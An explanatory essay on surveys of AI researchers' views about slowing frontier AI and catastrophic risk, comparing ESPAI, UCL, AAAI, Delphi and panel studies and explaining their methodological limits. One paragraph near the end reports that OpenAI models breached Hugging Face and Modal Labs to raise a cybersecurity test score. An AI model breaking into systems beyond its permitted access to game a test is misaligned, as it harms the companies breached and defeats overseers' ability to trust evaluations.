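*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% preferred slower progress. A gap of at least 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the new survey had only 100 respondents. But the two surveys asked different questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported the results of the 2024 UCL survey, which used a third version of the question.

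| Survey | What researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | The rate of global AI progress that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
| UCL, June and July 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% against, 29% in favor |
| Sandle, November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favor |

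ESPAI asked which speed would lead to the best future, not whether anyone should try to bring that speed about. A researcher might think slower progress would be safer but oppose a slowdown because only the most careful companies would comply. Someone who is happy with the current speed can still object to the UCL statement about developing AI "as quickly as possible", so the 40% who objected include an unknown number of people who did not want to slow down.

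The 2023 question also covered all AI progress, while the newer result concerns frontier development. A university researcher who works on medical imaging could support limits on a few large laboratories without expecting any effect on their own work. ESPAI's slowest option was "much slower", which 5% chose, so people who wanted development to stop could not say so.

A less obvious problem is that ESPAI asked people to compare their preferred speed with the current one, and the current speed has changed. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, wrote that the pace of progress "is itself accelerating". If AI now advances noticeably faster than in 2023 and all the 2023 respondents still have the same ideal speed in mind, the 27% who were content with the 2023 speed would join the 35% who already wanted slower progress, for a total of 62%. Some of those who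 wanted faster progress in 2023 might join them.

Differences in who responds could have a similar effect. If 35% of a field wants to slow down, and those people are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey on the subject, they will make up 52% of respondents.

Even if support for slowing down really has risen from 35% to more than half, researchers have not necessarily become more polarized. Many people in the middle could have moved a little in the same direction, as they did on safety research between 2016 and 2022. For the field to have split, the group wanting much faster development would also have had to grow, or at least stay the same size while the middle shrank. A single figure for support can't distinguish these cases or show whether the supporters are concentrated in particular subfields or companies.

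### High risks and high benefits

The survey by Bao and colleagues (2025) shows in more detail how AI scientists combine hope and worry. It analyzed answers from 2,352 AI scientists using latent profile analysis, which finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers when group membership isn't known beforehand.

The analyst begins by choosing a number of profiles, for example two, and gives each one a provisional share of the population and a provisional average answer to every question. The next step is to calculate how likely each person is to belong to each profile:

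chance of belonging to profile k = (share of k × fit with k) ÷ (sum of share × fit over all profiles)

Here "fit" means how common the person's answers would be among members of that profile. The analyst then recalculates each profile's share and averages, weighting each person by these chances, and repeats both calculations until the results stop changing.

Suppose scientists in one profile rate the risks of AI at 2 out of 5 on average, and those in another rate them at 4. In both profiles, the risk ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and views of the benefits are the same. A rating of 3.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely in the more worried profile. If the profiles are equally common, a scientist who gives that rating has a 73% chance of belonging to the worried one. If the worried profile is twice as common, the chance is 84%.

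Analysts repeat the procedure with three profiles, four, five and so on. Adding profiles almost always improves the fit, so they usually compare the results using a score that penalizes extra profiles. They also consider whether the profiles make sense, and they choose the names.

Bao and colleagues compared the scientists with members of the public, and O'Donovan and colleagues give the results for both.

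| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists is "ambivalent", meaning that they see both high risks and high benefits. They don't belong on either side of an argument between people who welcome AI and people who fear it. Even if everyone in the positive and skeptical groups belongs on one side or the other, those groups make up only 30% of the scientists.

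Positive and skeptical people together make up 30% of both scientists and the public. Among scientists, positive people outnumber skeptics by about two to one, while among the public, skeptics outnumber positive people by almost six to one. The clearest contrast in these results is therefore between scientists and the public, rather than between two halves of the research community.

The large ambivalent group is consistent with the 2023 ESPAI, in which about a third of respondents expected good outcomes on balance but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts also found that, for each of 11 possible problems with AI, at least a third of those who rated it thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

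Still, two ambivalent scientists could disagree sharply about extinction. One might be thinking of fraud and misinformation and put the risk of extinction near zero, while the other puts it at 30%. They could also disagree about how fast AI should advance, because someone who sees great benefits and great risks has reasons both to speed up and to slow down.

The results also don't prove that scientists form five natural groups. Latent profile analysis can divide a population into profiles even if people's views vary smoothly, because several overlapping profiles may fit a lopsided distribution better than one. The size of each group is also uncertain because only 8% of the scientists contacted responded. Without an earlier survey of the same kind, nobody can tell whether the ambivalent group is growing or shrinking.

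### Doubts about scaling

In a survey published in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its members about issues they felt the public debate represented poorly. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

A researcher can doubt that larger versions of current systems will lead to AGI and still expect another method to get there, so doubts about scaling don't show that most researchers dismiss the risk of extinction. Suppose one researcher sees a 10% chance that scaling produces AGI and a 60% chance that a new approach does, while another sees a 70% chance for scaling and none for anything else. If both think AGI would carry a 10% risk of extinction, both put the overall risk from AGI at 7%, yet they would give opposite answers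 to the question about scaling.

The same survey found that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Researchers could choose the first option because they worry about biased hiring software or because they worry about extinction, so the result suggests broad agreement on a principle but doesn't show how dangerous they think AI is.

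Opinion about scaling may also have changed since the survey. *Pacing the Frontier* says that by July 2026 the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

### Why some newer figures look higher

Some estimates of catastrophic risk since 2023 are far above ESPAI's, but they don't show that machine learning researchers have become more worried. One set comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 272 AI experts from several countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts considered how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If the world carried on as usual, they put 18 of the risks above 10%. With practical safeguards in place, five were still above 10%:

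- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralization of power

These percentages are higher than ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction, even though they cover only five years, but they measure a broader category of harm. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. An expert could be certain that AI will do financial damage on this scale and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

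The study is also poorly suited to measuring disagreement, because it used the Delphi method. In a typical Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This lets them learn from one another, but it also encourages those with unusual views to move towards the rest. If the answers are closer together in the final round, the feedback may be the cause, so the result wouldn't show that experts outside the study had come to agree.

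*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also reported a very high estimate. It asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a question closely adapted from ESPAI's general extinction question. The answers given before the event differed sharply from those in the 2023 ESPAI.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Harvard audience |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | In the range 40–60% |
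| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists four likely reasons for the gap. The audience members had chosen to attend and were not a sample of AI researchers. They picked a range instead of typing a number, so 41% and 59% both counted as 50% in the mean. The organizers also added a comment in parentheses containing the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development without safeguards. More than two years of AI progress had also passed. Because all four things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed, and the same problem arises when comparing the November 2026 result on slowing down with the 2023 ESPAI.

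### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by questioning the same experts repeatedly. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, leads the project and also worked on the 2022 comparison of AI experts with existential-risk experts. Gizmodo reported that the institute had approached computer scientists, economists, people in industry and AI researchers.

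A panel, which surveys the same people each round, can detect changes with far fewer people than a survey that draws a new sample each time, because it compares each person's second answer with their first. If people's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 300 measures a change in the mean as precisely as two separate samples of 1,500 each.

In the early finding that Gizmodo described, the experts expected superintelligent AI to arrive much later than technology executives had promised. This doesn't show how likely the experts thought a catastrophe was, since someone can expect superintelligence to arrive late and still fear it.

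An average forecast also can't show whether the experts have come closer to agreeing. To test that, the institute would have to ask about catastrophe in the same words each round and publish the spread of answers, preferably for the people who answered every time. Otherwise the spread could shrink just because experts with extreme views had dropped out.

The panel also mixes professions. If economists moved towards AI researchers' estimates, disagreement across the whole panel could fall even if AI researchers were as divided as before. The results to compare with ESPAI would be those for machine learning researchers alone.

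### Before and after the incidents of 2026

Nearly all the surveys of AI experts since 2023 took place before the AI incidents and warnings of summer 2026.

| Survey | When people answered |
|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 |
| UCL | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Pew | August to October 2024 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 |
| Bao and colleagues | No later than 2025 |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | No later than 2025 |
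| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 |

In July 2026, Axios reported that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach had also broken into another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, previously a leading advocate of faster development, later said the world might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. In early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" once a person understands how serious the stakes are.

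Only the survey Sandle described could have captured researchers' reactions to these events, and only if it collected answers after them. Even then, it would be hard to tell what had changed. Some researchers may have become more afraid of extinction. Others may have concluded that AI companies have poor security, which is a good reason to slow down even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0%. Researchers who already wanted to slow down may also find it easier to say so once the head of a leading laboratory has talked about it. Reactions to a dramatic incident can fade, so a survey taken a few weeks after one may not show what researchers will think a year later.

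Another ESPAI wave could distinguish between some of these explanations, because the 2023 questionnaire asked about both extinction and the pace of progress. If support for slower progress rose while estimates of extinction risk stayed the same, fear of extinction would probably not be the main reason. If the incidents made researchers doubt that people can control advanced AI, their answers to the loss of control question should be higher than in 2023. AI Impacts would need to publish the spread of those answers as well as the median to show whether researchers had also moved further apart.
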